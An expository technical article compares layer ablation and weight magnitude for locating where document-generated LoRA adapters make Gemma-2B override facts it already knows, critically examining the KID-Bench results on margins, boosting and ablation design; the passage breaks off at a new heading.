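# Causal layer ablation versus weight magnitude for locating where language models override prior knowledge

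## Prior knowledge, contradicting documents and generated adapters

A language model's prior knowledge is what it answers from its pretrained weights alone, with no document in the prompt. Researchers can add new weights that contradict a piece of that knowledge, and the model then sometimes gives the new answer instead of the old one, which is called an override. Causal layer ablation and weight magnitude are two methods for finding the layers responsible. Ablation removes the added weights from a group of layers and counts how many answers revert, while the magnitude method ranks layers by the size of their added weights. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) applied both methods to one model and got different results. The largest added weights were in the middle layers, but removing the added weights from the late layers reverted the most answers.

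One of the test documents used by Cheng and colleagues is the single sentence "The capital of France has been moved to Lyon." Gemma-2B, a small Google model, answers Paris when asked for the capital of France, and it still did so after the researchers added weights generated from that sentence. On 69 questions about very well-known facts, tested with documents like this one, the model gave the document's answer 46.4% of the time. This rose to 71.0% when the researchers multiplied the added weights in selected layers (boosting).

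### Layers, the residual stream and logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 in this model. A layer never replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result, so that each token position carries a running sum, the residual stream. With x_l for the vector entering layer l:

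x_(l+1) = x_l + (attention output of layer l) + (feed-forward output of layer l)

Attention moves information between positions. In the question "What is the capital of France?", only attention can carry information about "France" to the last position. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. In Gemma-2B, it expands the vector to 9,216 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the down-projection, which reduces it to 2,304 numbers so that it can be added to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers have described feed-forward blocks as a kind of key-value memory, in which an input pattern matches a key and the corresponding value pushes the output towards certain words. According to the work that Cheng and colleagues draw on, most recall of facts such as France–capital–Paris happens in the feed-forward blocks of the middle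 layers.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding adds the highest-scoring token to the answer, and the process repeats. To override Paris with Lyon at that step, a weight change has to make Lyon's logit higher than Paris's.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a logit can be divided into a share from each layer, but these shares are not independent. A weight change in layer 5 adds its own term to the sum and also alters the input to layers 6, 7 and so on, which then compute something different with unchanged weights. Part of a weight change's effect may therefore occur several layers later.

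### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each pretrained matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W̃ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and d′ columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d′ columns. The rank r is small and α is a fixed scale. The down-projection of one Gemma-2B layer has about 21 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 92,160, less than half a percent of that. A compares the incoming vector with eight patterns, and B uses the eight results to mix eight output directions. Whatever the document, the adapter can change a layer's output only within the space those eight directions span.

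The adapter is the set of these changes across layers. Cheng and colleagues list r = 8 and α = 45.25, so the multiplier α/r is about 5.7. The pretrained W stays separate from BA, so an experimenter can set BA to zero in any layer and recover that layer's original weights exactly.

### From a document to an adapter

Gradient descent normally produces A and B, taking minutes to hours for each new document. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, produces them in a single pass. The override experiments use adapters from a hypernetwork that Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues built at Sakana AI and described in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026).

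Doc-to-LoRA first runs the document through the unmodified language model and records the vectors that enter each layer, one per token. For each layer, eight learned queries then attend over the recorded vectors and condense them into eight new ones, however long the document is. Output heads convert each of the eight into one row of A and one column of B. The resulting adapter changes only the down-projection of each feed-forward block, with a rank-8 update. The system splits documents longer than about 8,000 tokens into chunks and stacks their adapters, which raises the rank, but the Lyon sentence needs only one chunk. The whole process takes less than a second. On SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension test, a model with the adapter and no document reached 82.5% of the score it got with the document in its prompt.

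*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes this design as independent per layer. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) see that as a weakness because the vectors recorded at a given depth contain information only from the layers below, so the change to an early layer cannot take account of the changes further up. Their hypernetwork passes information between layers in both directions and generates rank-8 changes for all the linear matrices in a layer, including attention. No step in Doc-to-LoRA assigns a fact to a layer, which matters for locating an override. Its training adjusts the generator so that all 26 changes together produce the right output, and any specialization among the layers is a by-product.

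The training target is the model's own behaviour with the document in view. For a document c and a question x, Charakorn and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between two sets of predictions for the answer y:

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_(θ+H(c))(y | x) )

The first set comes from the unmodified model θ with the document in its prompt, and the second comes from the model with the generated adapter H(c) and no document. The training data contain about 3.2 million passages, most of them educational web text and the rest from question-answering datasets. A larger model wrote ten questions for each web passage. No passages were selected because they contradicted the model, and the objective has no term for how strongly the model already favored another answer, so a passage about an obscure company counts the same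 as one that gives France a different capital.

Doc-to-LoRA learns to imitate what the model would answer after reading the document, so Cheng and colleagues are slightly inaccurate in calling its objective a reconstruction loss. The difference matters for conflicts because a model that has read the Lyon sentence may still answer Paris. In their own comparison, Gemma-2B with the document in an ordinary prompt gave the document's answer on only 63.8% of the questions about very well-known facts. On the rest, an adapter that imitated the model perfectly would not have overridden its prior knowledge either. The ceiling for Doc-to-LoRA is probably somewhat higher than 63.8%, since many of its training prompts told the model to answer from the given text. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) raise the same limit in *Internalizer*, which generates adapters for a model of 284 billion parameters, against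 2 to 7 billion for Doc-to-LoRA. They object that Doc-to-LoRA's training objective lets a weak model's own answers control what the adapter takes in, and they train on the text of the documents themselves.

A generated adapter also encodes more than the facts in its document. Charakorn and colleagues generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the model SQuAD questions. The sentence was irrelevant to the questions, but the score fell to 0.096, from 0.201 for the plain model. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared Doc-to-LoRA adapters for Gemma-2B with adapters fine-tuned on the same passages. The average Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, was 30.2 for the generated adapters and 5.6 or 3.5 for the fine-tuned ones, depending on the training method. The generated adapters also resembled one another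 more. A single direction accounted for 15.5% of their combined squared size, compared with 0.6% and 1.5% for the two fine-tuned sets. So part of the weight change generated from the Lyon sentence would also be generated from almost any other sentence.

### KID-Bench

To measure overrides, Cheng and colleagues wrote KID-Bench, which has 489 questions and a short document for each underlying fact. 245 questions concern invented people, companies and treaties, 50 are meant to combine a new fact with an old one, and 194 are conflicts. They sorted the conflicts by hand into light, medium and deep, according to how well established they judged the contradicted fact to be. The last column gives Gemma-2B's accuracy with the unmodified adapter from Doc-to-LoRA.

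| Type | Questions | Example document | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 245 | ZephyrTech was founded in 2021 | When was ZephyrTech founded? | 96.7% |
| Combination | 50 | NordFjord is a Finnish company | What currency does Finland use? | 68.0% |
| Light conflict | 64 | The 2028 Olympics are in Berlin | Where are the 2028 Olympics? | 57.8% |
| Medium conflict | 61 | The speed of light is 250,000 km/s | What is the speed of light? | 55.7% |
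| Deep conflict | 69 | The capital of France is now Lyon | What is the capital of France? | 46.4% |

The contrast between the first row and the last is the main reason to think that prior knowledge interferes. The adapter can carry a fact from a document into an answer, since it does so almost every time the model has no competing answer. (The combination example is a poor one because anyone can name Finland's currency without having heard of NordFjord.) The overrides also depend on using the right document. With an adapter made from an unrelated text, such as one about bonsai or sourdough, the model gave the fabricated answer to a conflict question once in 30 tries.

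The model generates up to 64 tokens with greedy decoding, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected substring, ignoring capitalization. For a conflict question, that substring is the document's answer, here "Lyon". This rule can overcount overrides, because "The capital of France is Paris, not Lyon" would count as one. It is unclear how often such answers occur. Requiring whole-word matches changed one verdict on a separate set of 40 questions with a different editing method, but this stricter rule would still count that sentence as an override.

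The opposite kind of error matters more for experiments that remove parts of an adapter. An accuracy of zero means only that "Lyon" did not appear. A model that has gone back to its prior knowledge and answers "Paris" gets the same score as one that produces a third city or a string of nonsense.

KID-Bench also does not guarantee that the model held the contradicted fact in the first place. In the run with unrelated documents, Gemma-2B without any adapter gave the recorded true answer to 24 of the 30 conflict questions. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, a larger test of SHINE adapters, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept only facts that the base model answered correctly, which left 3,268 examples. They then supplied one false answer through the adapter and a different one through the prompt. The model gave the adapter's answer in 27.2% of cases, the original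 fact in 8.8%, and the prompt's answer in most of the rest. The third source makes their setting harder to compare with the Lyon case.

The 69 deep-conflict questions test only 24 facts, each phrased two or three ways, and phrasings of one fact tend to succeed or fail together. Across all 72 conflict facts, the unboosted adapter got every phrasing right on 32, every phrasing wrong on 26, and had mixed results on 14. The paper's 95% interval for the deep score, 35.1% to 58.0%, treats the questions as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. A difference of a few percentage points between two groups of layers could be due to one or two facts.

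Suppose a document of this kind succeeds, and the model's answer changes from Paris to Lyon. Twenty-six down-projections have each received a rank-8 change, all generated from the same sentence. To try to find which layers' changes cause the new answer, an experimenter can measure the size of the changes without running the model, or remove some of them, ask the question again and see whether the answer returns to Paris.

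## What it means for a model to override prior knowledge

Whether Gemma-2B answers Paris or Lyon depends on the gap between their logits. Cheng and colleagues divide this gap into a part from the base model and a part from the adapter.

### The two margins

Let ℓ(y) be the base model's logit for an answer y, and ℓ′(y) the logit for the same answer with the adapter in place. The pretrained answer is y_pre (Paris) and the document's answer is y_doc (Lyon). The prior margin is the lead that the base model gives its own answer:

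prior margin = ℓ(y_pre) − ℓ(y_doc)

The adapter changes both logits. The adapter margin is the change for the document's answer minus the change for the pretrained answer:

adapter margin = [ℓ′(y_doc) − ℓ(y_doc)] − [ℓ′(y_pre) − ℓ(y_pre)]

Lyon beats Paris when ℓ′(y_doc) > ℓ′(y_pre). Writing each new logit as the old logit plus its change, and collecting the old logits on the right, gives the override condition:

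adapter margin > prior margin

Suppose the base model gives Paris a logit of 12 and Lyon a logit of 7, a prior margin of 5 in favor of Paris. An adapter adds 3 to Lyon and subtracts 1 from Paris, so the adapter's margin is 4 in favor of Lyon. Paris now has 11 and Lyon 10, and the model still answers Paris. If an experimenter multiplies the adapter by 1.5 and both changes grow in proportion, Lyon has 11.5 and Paris 10.5, so the model overrides its prior and answers Lyon. Any factor above 1.25 would produce the same answer.

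The difference between two logits is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. With a margin of 5, Paris is about 148 times as likely as Lyon. The unboosted adapter in this example reduces that to less than 3 times, but the output doesn't change, so an adapter can have a large effect even when the override fails.

The condition compares only two answers, while the output depends on every token in the vocabulary. An adapter that lowered the logit for Paris by 6, to 6, and left Lyon at 7 would satisfy the condition, but if Marseille had a logit of 8, the model would answer Marseille. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) reports something similar with words redefined in the prompt. Replacing some of the model's internal activations with ones from another test item lowered the familiar answer's logit, but the intended answer's logit also fell, too far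 for it to regain its lead.

### Why scaling works only approximately

Multiplying A by 1.5 in one layer makes that layer's added term 1.5 times as large for a given input. The logits do not necessarily grow in proportion, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the altered sum. Cheng and colleagues also boost only some layers, usually the quarter with the largest generated weights, so the other layers' contribution to the adapter margin does not grow. If the boosted layers supplied 2 of the 4 points in the example, a factor of 1.5 would produce a tie by raising the total to 5.

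A third answer can interfere even when every logit changes in exact proportion to the factor. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied steering, in which an experimenter adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a model's internal state. They proved for a simplified model with linear logits that most target tokens become more likely and then less likely as the multiple grows. The tokens whose logits grow fastest eventually take nearly all the probability. Tests on eleven language models supported the theory. Lyon's lead over Paris could likewise keep growing while another token passes both.

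### Novel facts have no stored rival

Gemma-2B has no stored founding year for the invented company ZephyrTech, so no wrong year should have a large lead over 2021, and a small boost from the adapter can decide the answer. This fits the 96.7% accuracy on novel facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, also separates facts that contradict prior knowledge from facts that only add to it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested premises given in the prompt. Models without special fine-tuning answered 60–75% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the premise was new information, but only about 50%, or chance, when it contradicted their prior knowledge.

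A model can have a preference even without a stored rival answer. On 77 of 100 novel questions, Gemma-2B without an adapter gave its most likely first token a probability of about one half or more. Some of these tokens may have begun an invented answer, and others only a sentence, such as "ZephyrTech was founded". Cheng and colleagues measured the two margins only for conflicts, so the small prior margin on novel questions is an inference from the high accuracy.

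### Accuracy falls for the strongest priors

If overrides fail because the prior margin is too large, accuracy should fall as prior knowledge gets stronger. It did fall across the three tiers that the researchers sorted by hand, from 57.8% on light conflicts to 55.7% on the middle tier and 46.4% on deep conflicts. This gradient could be noise, although the researchers write that it "is not noise". A gap as large as the one between light and deep conflicts would arise by chance almost one time in five even if the questions were independent, which they are not. The other two models they tested hardly show a gradient. Mistral-7B scored 53.6% on deep conflicts and 55.8% on all conflicts, and Qwen-4B scored 33.3% and 35.6%.

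Cheng and colleagues measured prior strength for each question as the average log-probability that Gemma-2B gives to the tokens of the true answer, then sorted the 194 conflicts into quartiles. The unboosted adapter succeeded on 68% of conflicts in the quartile with the weakest priors and 16% in the quartile with the strongest.

Nearly all of the drop is in the top quartile. The adapter produced 103 overrides in total, which leaves an average override rate of about 64% for the two middle quartiles. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern, with rates of 55%, 59%, 58% and 19% across four bins of increasing prior strength, although the last bin has only 16 questions. A very strong prior seems to prevent most overrides, while differences among weaker priors matter little. About 50 of Gemma's 91 failures were outside the top quartile. A strong prior is a less convincing explanation for those, and in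 many of them the adapter may have pushed too weakly or in the wrong direction.

Zheng and colleagues provide independent support from three-way conflicts using SHINE adapters on Qwen3-8B. They measured prior strength as the probability of the correct answer's first token, which averaged 0.962 when the model kept the original fact and 0.885 when it gave the adapter's false answer. The model already knew every fact in their test, so the comparison is between strong priors and even stronger ones.

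The log-probability of the true answer is only a proxy for the prior margin because it leaves out the document's answer. Gemma-2B could give Paris the same probability in two tests, but a document naming Kuala Lumpur as the capital of France would probably face a larger margin than one naming Lyon. The log-probability also doesn't measure how often the fact appeared in training, which Cheng and colleagues believe determines the margin. They could not test that directly because the training data for Gemma and Mistral are not public. For 142 questions, they looked at how common the words of the true answer are in general text. This barely correlated with the log-probability (|r| ≈ 0.14), and the adapter did slightly better against true answers made of common words (64%) than against those made of rarer ones (53%). Word frequency is a poor proxy for how often a fact appears, so the link between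 training frequency and the margin remains a hypothesis.

### The 194 correct predictions

Cheng and colleagues call the failure "a magnitude problem", meaning that the adapter pushes in the right direction but not hard enough. Their strongest evidence comes from measuring both margins on all 194 conflicts. The override condition correctly predicted every result, with 85 overrides and 109 failures.

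This test is nearly circular. Subtracting one definition from the other makes the base model's logits cancel:

adapter margin − prior margin = ℓ′(y_doc) − ℓ′(y_pre)

The condition therefore holds exactly when the adapted model gives Lyon a higher logit than Paris. The researchers compared it with whether the adapted model preferred Lyon, which depends on the same two logits from the same run. The two could differ only if a third token had a higher logit than both answers and the researchers looked at the top token instead of comparing just the two answers. Their text refers to the top token, while the caption of their results table refers to the adapter's preference. If they compared just the two answers, the condition would match the outcome even for an adapter with random weights.

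The count of 85 also disagrees with the paper's main results, in which the same unboosted adapter produced 103 overrides. So on at least 18 questions, the written answer contained the document's answer even though the logits favored the pretrained one. This is most likely because the margins describe one token position, while the grader searches up to 64 tokens of text. An answer that begins with "The capital of France is" could still continue with either Paris or Lyon. Numbers are also hard to compare at one position because Gemma splits them into digits, so 250,000 and 299,792 begin with the same token. Lenient grading could also explain part of the gap, since the grader counts "Paris, not Lyon" as an override.

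*My Answer is C* (2024) found a similar disagreement in instruction-tuned models, whose first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions often did not match the answers they wrote. In model editing, where researchers change single facts in a model's weights, an edit still usually counts as successful if the new fact has a lower loss than the old one (*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, 2025), even though the model can pass that test and write something else.

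### The adapter margin is not constant

The override condition is true whatever causes the failures, so it does not by itself explain why stronger priors survive more often. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues first argued that the adapter margin is roughly constant across documents, because the hypernetwork's training does not account for the strength of the model's prior on the contradicted fact. As the prior margin grows, it would then eventually exceed the adapter margin.

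Their measurements contradict this, because the standard deviation of the adapter margin was 1.61 times its mean. Later in the paper they withdraw the claim and replace it with a weaker one, that the adapter margin is independent of the prior margin on the same question. They plot the two margins against each other but give no correlation coefficient.

The training objective also gives little reason to expect the adapter's margin to be independent of the prior margin. Doc-to-LoRA learns to imitate the model with the document in its prompt. Suppose that model favors Lyon over Paris by 2. To match this, the adapter would need a margin of 7 where the prior margin is 5, and a margin of 10 where it is 8. An ideal adapter's margin would therefore increase with the prior margin. Generated adapters may fall short of this because their training contained few conflicts, but that has to be measured.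 Documents in prompts do seem to push harder against stronger priors. Wang found that each extra nat (a unit of log-probability) of preference for the familiar answer reduced the intended answer's lead by only about 0.1 nat, whereas a constant push would have reduced it by about 1.

### What boosting shows

Boosting is a better test of the magnitude claim, since it makes the added weights larger without changing their direction within a layer. If the adapter pushes weakly towards Lyon, a larger factor should produce the override. If it pushes away from Lyon, a larger factor should make the failure worse. Cheng and colleagues tried nine factors on the 69 deep-conflict questions, with these accuracies:

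| Boosting factor | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 1.25 | 52.2% | 62.3% |
| 1.50 | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| 1.75 | 60.9% | 69.6% |
| 2.00 | 68.1% | 72.5% |
| 2.25 | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| 2.50 | 69.6% | 76.8% |
| 2.75 | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| 3.00 | 76.8% | 73.9% |

Gemma-2B's overrides rose from 32 to 53. For the 21 questions gained, the adapter evidently contained a usable signal that was too weak, which is the best evidence that magnitude is part of the problem. The other 16 questions still failed when the boosted weights were three times their original size. They may need an even larger factor, or the adapter may not push towards the document's answer at all.

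The researchers expected an S-shaped curve and fitted a logistic function to the Gemma results. In their account, each question has a threshold equal to its prior margin divided by its adapter margin. The curve shows the share of thresholds below a given factor, so its shape depends on how the thresholds are spread. The measurements start at 46.4%, so the lower half of the S is missing. A straight line fits the nine points almost as well, with a typical error of 1.9 percentage points versus 1.6 for the logistic curve.

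*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for the underlying arithmetic. It models steering as a shift in the log-odds between two answers that depends on the steering strength but not on the prompt. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities Llama-3.1-8B gave on held-out tests. Its S-curves describe the probability of an answer, while the KID-Bench curve counts questions that change from failure to success. Steering with a fixed vector is also simpler than scaling an adapter, whose effect depends on the input.

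Mistral-7B's accuracy peaked at a boosting factor of 2.5 and then fell by two questions. Cheng and colleagues take the earlier peak as a second confirmation, arguing that Mistral needs less boosting because it starts from a higher accuracy. But starting accuracy only measures how many questions the model already answers correctly, not how close the others are to their thresholds.

A stricter test would compare each question's predicted threshold with the smallest factor that works. In the Paris and Lyon example, the predicted threshold is 5/4, or 1.25. The researchers measured both margins and searched for the smallest working factor on the same 194 questions, but they report only its average, which was 1.26 for light conflicts and 1.50 for deep ones. These averages seem to exclude questions that no factor solved. Counting the 16 remaining deep failures at 4.0, the largest factor in the search,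 would raise the deep average to about 2. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the factor from the question's text and the strength of the prior. Its average error was 0.77, against 0.89 for always guessing 1.75, so most of the variation between questions remained unexplained.

The magnitude account also implies that a model with a weaker adapter needs more boosting, and this was true of Qwen-4B. The largest weight magnitude in any layer of its adapter was about 0.27, compared with about 1.0 for Gemma-2B. Boosting by 3.0 raised Qwen's accuracy on all 194 conflicts from 35.6% to 74.7%. Cheng and colleagues say their account predicts this outcome quantitatively, but they found the factor by calibration. Scaling Gemma's usual factor of 1.75 in strict proportion to the weights would have given about 6.5, so the result supports the prediction that Qwen needs a larger factor,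 but not that the factor scales proportionally.

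## What removing a group of layers tests

The adapter margin measures the combined effect of all 26 weight changes, so it doesn't show which layers produce that effect. Adapter ablation can show this because it removes the changes from one group of layers at a time and keeps the rest.

### The procedure

An experimenter first asks every question with the full adapter and records the answers. The experimenter then chooses a group of layers, such as the first nine of Gemma-2B's 26, and sets B to zero there, which restores those layers' pretrained weights. After asking every question again and recording the new answers, the experimenter puts the original B back before moving on to the next group. Otherwise, the adapter would be missing from two groups during the second measurement. In KID-Bench each document has its own adapter, so the experimenter repeats the whole cycle for each document.

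Keeping the text of each answer as well as the number correct is useful because the total can stay the same while some answers change from Lyon to Paris and others from Paris to Lyon. The text also shows whether the model went back to answering Paris or produced nonsense, which get the same KID-Bench score.

If the model answers Paris again once the adapter's changes to the late layers are removed, it would have answered Paris had the adapter left those layers alone. This result applies only to that adapter at that strength. Suppose the prior margin for Paris is 5 and the adapter margin for Lyon is 7, of which the late layers supply 3. Removing their changes leaves 4, which is less than 5, so the model answers Paris. If the experimenter had first boosted the other layers so that they supplied 6, the same removal would leave Lyon ahead. Cheng and colleagues ran their ablation on a boosted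 adapter, in which they had doubled the changes in the one-third of layers where those changes were largest. Their results therefore describe the boosted adapter, which may depend on different layers than the adapter Doc-to-LoRA generated.

The result also depends on the questions. If the prior margin were 3, the remaining 4 would be enough for the model to answer Lyon, and the same late layers would seem unimportant. Questions on which the model has stronger priors will tend to make more layer groups look necessary.

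### What to measure

A count of changed answers misses every effect too small to change an answer. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) encountered this problem in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, a study of a language model fine-tuned to rank search results. Removing the fine-tuning from a single attention head (one of 32 parallel units in each attention block) often left the ranking unchanged, so they also measured the gap between the relevant passage's score and the scores of the others. For an override, the logit gap between Lyon and Paris can reveal these smaller effects.

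Continuous measures have a different weakness, as they also pick up changes that don't affect the task. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked reasoning problems with a rank-1 adapter. They then removed the adapter from one layer at a time and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The predictions changed most for layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 out of 64, but this doesn't show that removing the adapter there makes the model reason worse.

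Removal can even lower a model's score on one reasonable measure and raise it on another. *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models with LoRA and then dropped the adapter from all layers above a chosen boundary. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this lowered the score for overlap with reference summaries from 33.7 to 32.5 on a summarization task. When a language model graded the same task for qualities such as accuracy and fluency, the score rose from 71.2 to 72.5. The paper's explanation is that the upper part of the adapter mostly teaches the model to imitate the format of the training answers. If so, the model needs that part of the adapter to match the reference wording but not to write a good summary.

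KID-Bench accepts any answer that contains "Lyon", so removing a group of layers that affects only the format or phrasing of the answer could have little effect on the score. This is an advantage if the aim is to locate the override.

### What takes the place of the removed part

Researchers use "ablation" for several interventions, which differ in what they substitute for the removed part. In the feed-forward block of an adapted layer, let h be the input vector to the down-projection. With the adapter in place, the block adds (W + (α/r)BA)h to the residual stream.

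| Intervention | What the block adds instead |
|---|---|
| Adapter ablation | Wh |
| Zero ablation | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over many prompts |
| Activation patching | Its output from a run on another prompt |
| Layer bypass | Nothing, and the layer's attention adds nothing either |

A layer bypass sets x_(l+1) = x_l, so the vector passes through the layer unchanged. The rest of Gemma-2B learned its weights with that layer present, so after a bypass the later layers receive vectors unlike the ones they learned to process. The model may then fail because it can no longer process the question. Removing the adapter from all 26 layers restores the original Gemma-2B, which answers Paris, but bypassing all 26 layers leaves no working model because the token vectors go straight to the output matrix.

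Perlman and colleagues returned each part to its base weights so that the drop in performance would reflect the value of fine-tuning that part. With zero or mean ablation, the drop would also have included the effect of destroying the part.

Zeroing a whole feed-forward block can lead to the opposite conclusion about an override from ablating only the adapter. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers probably hold much of what Gemma-2B knows about France and Paris. Zeroing one removes both the adapter's push towards Lyon and some of the support for Paris, so Lyon's lead could grow. Ablating the adapter in the same layer removes only the push towards Lyon. An experimenter could therefore correctly measure the layer as opposing the override with the first method and supporting it with the second.

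Mean ablation disrupts the model less than zeroing because it keeps the block's output at a typical value, but it still removes whatever the pretrained weights contributed on this particular question. Activation patching removes that contribution too, and also adds new information. If an activation from a question about Germany replaces one from a question about France, the model loses information about France and gains information about Germany, and the effect on the answer combines the two.

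Ablating the adapter in a layer restores the layer's pretrained weights, but usually not its original output. If the experimenter ablates the adapter only in the late layers, those layers still receive vectors that the adapter has altered in earlier layers. To restore the base model's exact output at that point, the experimenter would have to record it while running the base model on the same question, then patch it in.

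A partly removed adapter can also leave a model worse off than no adapter. Ward and colleagues removed every feed-forward change from their reasoning adapter and kept the attention changes. The model then scored below the base model on one of three benchmarks and poorly on the other two. When they removed the attention changes instead, the score fell but stayed above the base model's. The attention changes were trained alongside the feed-forward changes and seem to do harm without them. Doc-to-LoRA likewise trained with all 26 changes in place, so its training never covered a model with nine of them missing.

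### Necessary and sufficient

In an omit test, an experimenter removes one layer group's changes and keeps everything else. The group is necessary for an override if the override then fails. In a keep test, the experimenter keeps only that group's changes, and the group is sufficient if the override still occurs.

Suppose an adapter changes only two layers, X and Y, whose contributions add up, and the prior margin is 5. If each layer contributes 6, removing either one leaves 6, which is still enough for the model to answer Lyon. Either layer is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Removing only one layer at a time would therefore show no effect on the answer, even though the override depends on the adapter.

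If each layer contributes 3, the total of 6 produces the override but either layer alone falls short, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. The omit tests then identify both layers as important, while the keep tests identify neither. The strength of the prior can determine which case applies. For example, two layers that contribute 6 each both become necessary when the prior margin rises to 8.

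Perlman and colleagues ran both tests on RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with 32 layers and LoRA changes in both attention and feed-forward blocks. They removed or kept changes only in the attention blocks and left all the feed-forward changes in place. For each of 50 search queries, the model ranked 100 passages, one of which was relevant. They scored the rankings with NDCG, which equals 1 when the relevant passage comes first and falls as that passage moves down the list. The base model scored 0.199 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.911.

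In the keep tests, six-layer windows within layers 10–18 raised the score by more than 0.4 over the base model, more than half of the full gain of 0.712. In the omit tests, removing layers 13–18 caused the largest drop. The two tests therefore agree on the middle of the network, but they agree less about the early layers. Omitting windows from roughly the first 20 layers did more harm than omitting later ones, while the best windows to keep were within layers 10–18. The earliest layers may be necessary but not sufficient, perhaps because the middle layers rely on the earlier layers' output.

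The keep tests are weaker evidence for sufficiency than they look, because their gain is measured against the plain base model and so includes whatever the feed-forward changes achieve on their own. Keeping a single attention layer produced nearly the same gain almost everywhere, with larger gains at layers 14 and 29. This would be expected if much of the gain came from the feed-forward changes, which every keep test shared. Isolating the contribution of layers 10–18 would require subtracting the score with feed-forward changes alone.

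*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent keep test, though the paper is mainly about reconstructing written instructions from adapters. The researchers fine-tuned the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B on expert play in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. One version of the adapter also taught the model to give the command "inventory" just before the winning move, an arbitrary habit that the base model never showed. They then kept only part of the adapter and played 60 games. The counts below follow from the rates they published.

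| Part of the adapter kept | Games won | Games won with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54 | 54 |
| Layers 0–8 | 29 | 0 |
| Layers 9–18 | 50 | 31 |
| Layers 19–27 | 30 | 29 |
| Feed-forward changes, all layers | 55 | 55 |
| Attention changes, all layers | 46 | 4 |

A game counts as showing the habit only if the model also wins it. With layers 9–18, the model won 50 games and showed the habit in 31 of them. With layers 19–27, it won only 30 but showed the habit in 29. The changes in layers 19–27 seem to be nearly enough to produce the habit whenever the model wins, while the changes in layers 9–18 do more to make it win.

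The first nine layers were not sufficient for the habit, but they could still be necessary. The researchers kept layers 0–8 and removed the other 19, but they did not test omitting only layers 0–8. The feed-forward and attention results are more complete because there are only two parts, so keeping one is the same as omitting the other. The same two runs show that the feed-forward changes are sufficient for the habit and that they are necessary in nearly every game.

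Oddly, an adapter trained on the same games without the habit won 77% of the games with all its changes in place, but 93% with only those in layers 9–18. Swadha and colleagues attribute differences of a few games to noise, but this difference is ten games out of 60. The changes in the other layers may slightly harm play.

Chen and colleagues found something similar on ordinary tasks. With the upper part of the adapter removed, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 73.1% to 74.3%, and its score for translation from English to Chinese rose from 33.0 to 35.8, so the upper changes were not necessary for these tasks. The best boundary was usually between layers 15 and 20 out of 32. Chen and colleagues also trained a new adapter with changes only in the bottom 20 layers, which scored 73.9% on the math problems and 33.3 on translation, close to the full adapter. Retraining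 shows whether changing only the lower layers is enough to learn the task, whereas ablation shows which changes a finished adapter depends on. A group of layers can be necessary in one adapter even if a new adapter could be trained without it.

### Choosing the groups

Removing a small group of layers locates an effect more precisely, but removing a single layer may not change an answer, either because that layer contributes too little or because other layers make up for its loss. Removing a large group has a clearer effect but doesn't show which of its layers matter. On Gemma-2B, removing a third of the network at a time pointed to a different depth than removing single layers.

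Group sizes are easiest to compare when the measure stays the same. Perlman and colleagues found that layer 29 was one of the two most important single layers, but in their omit tests with windows of six, the layers up to about 20 mattered more. They used the gap between passage scores for single layers and NDCG for windows, so either the group size or the measure could explain the difference.

Where the layers are divided also affects the result. Cheng and colleagues split Gemma-2B into layers 0–8, 9–17 and 18–25. Suppose an override needed the changes in all of layers 16–19. Removing either the middle or the late group would then restore the answer "Paris", so the override would appear to involve two thirds of the network when it depended on only four layers. Testing overlapping blocks avoids this. A 26-layer model has 18 blocks of nine consecutive layers, and the block whose removal weakens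 the override most would show where the effect is centered.

Testing more groups makes it more likely that the largest drop is partly due to chance. To address this, Chen and colleagues chose the boundary on one set of examples and measured performance on another. The same method would work for overrides if the second set contained new facts and not just new phrasings of the old ones.

### An example of good reporting

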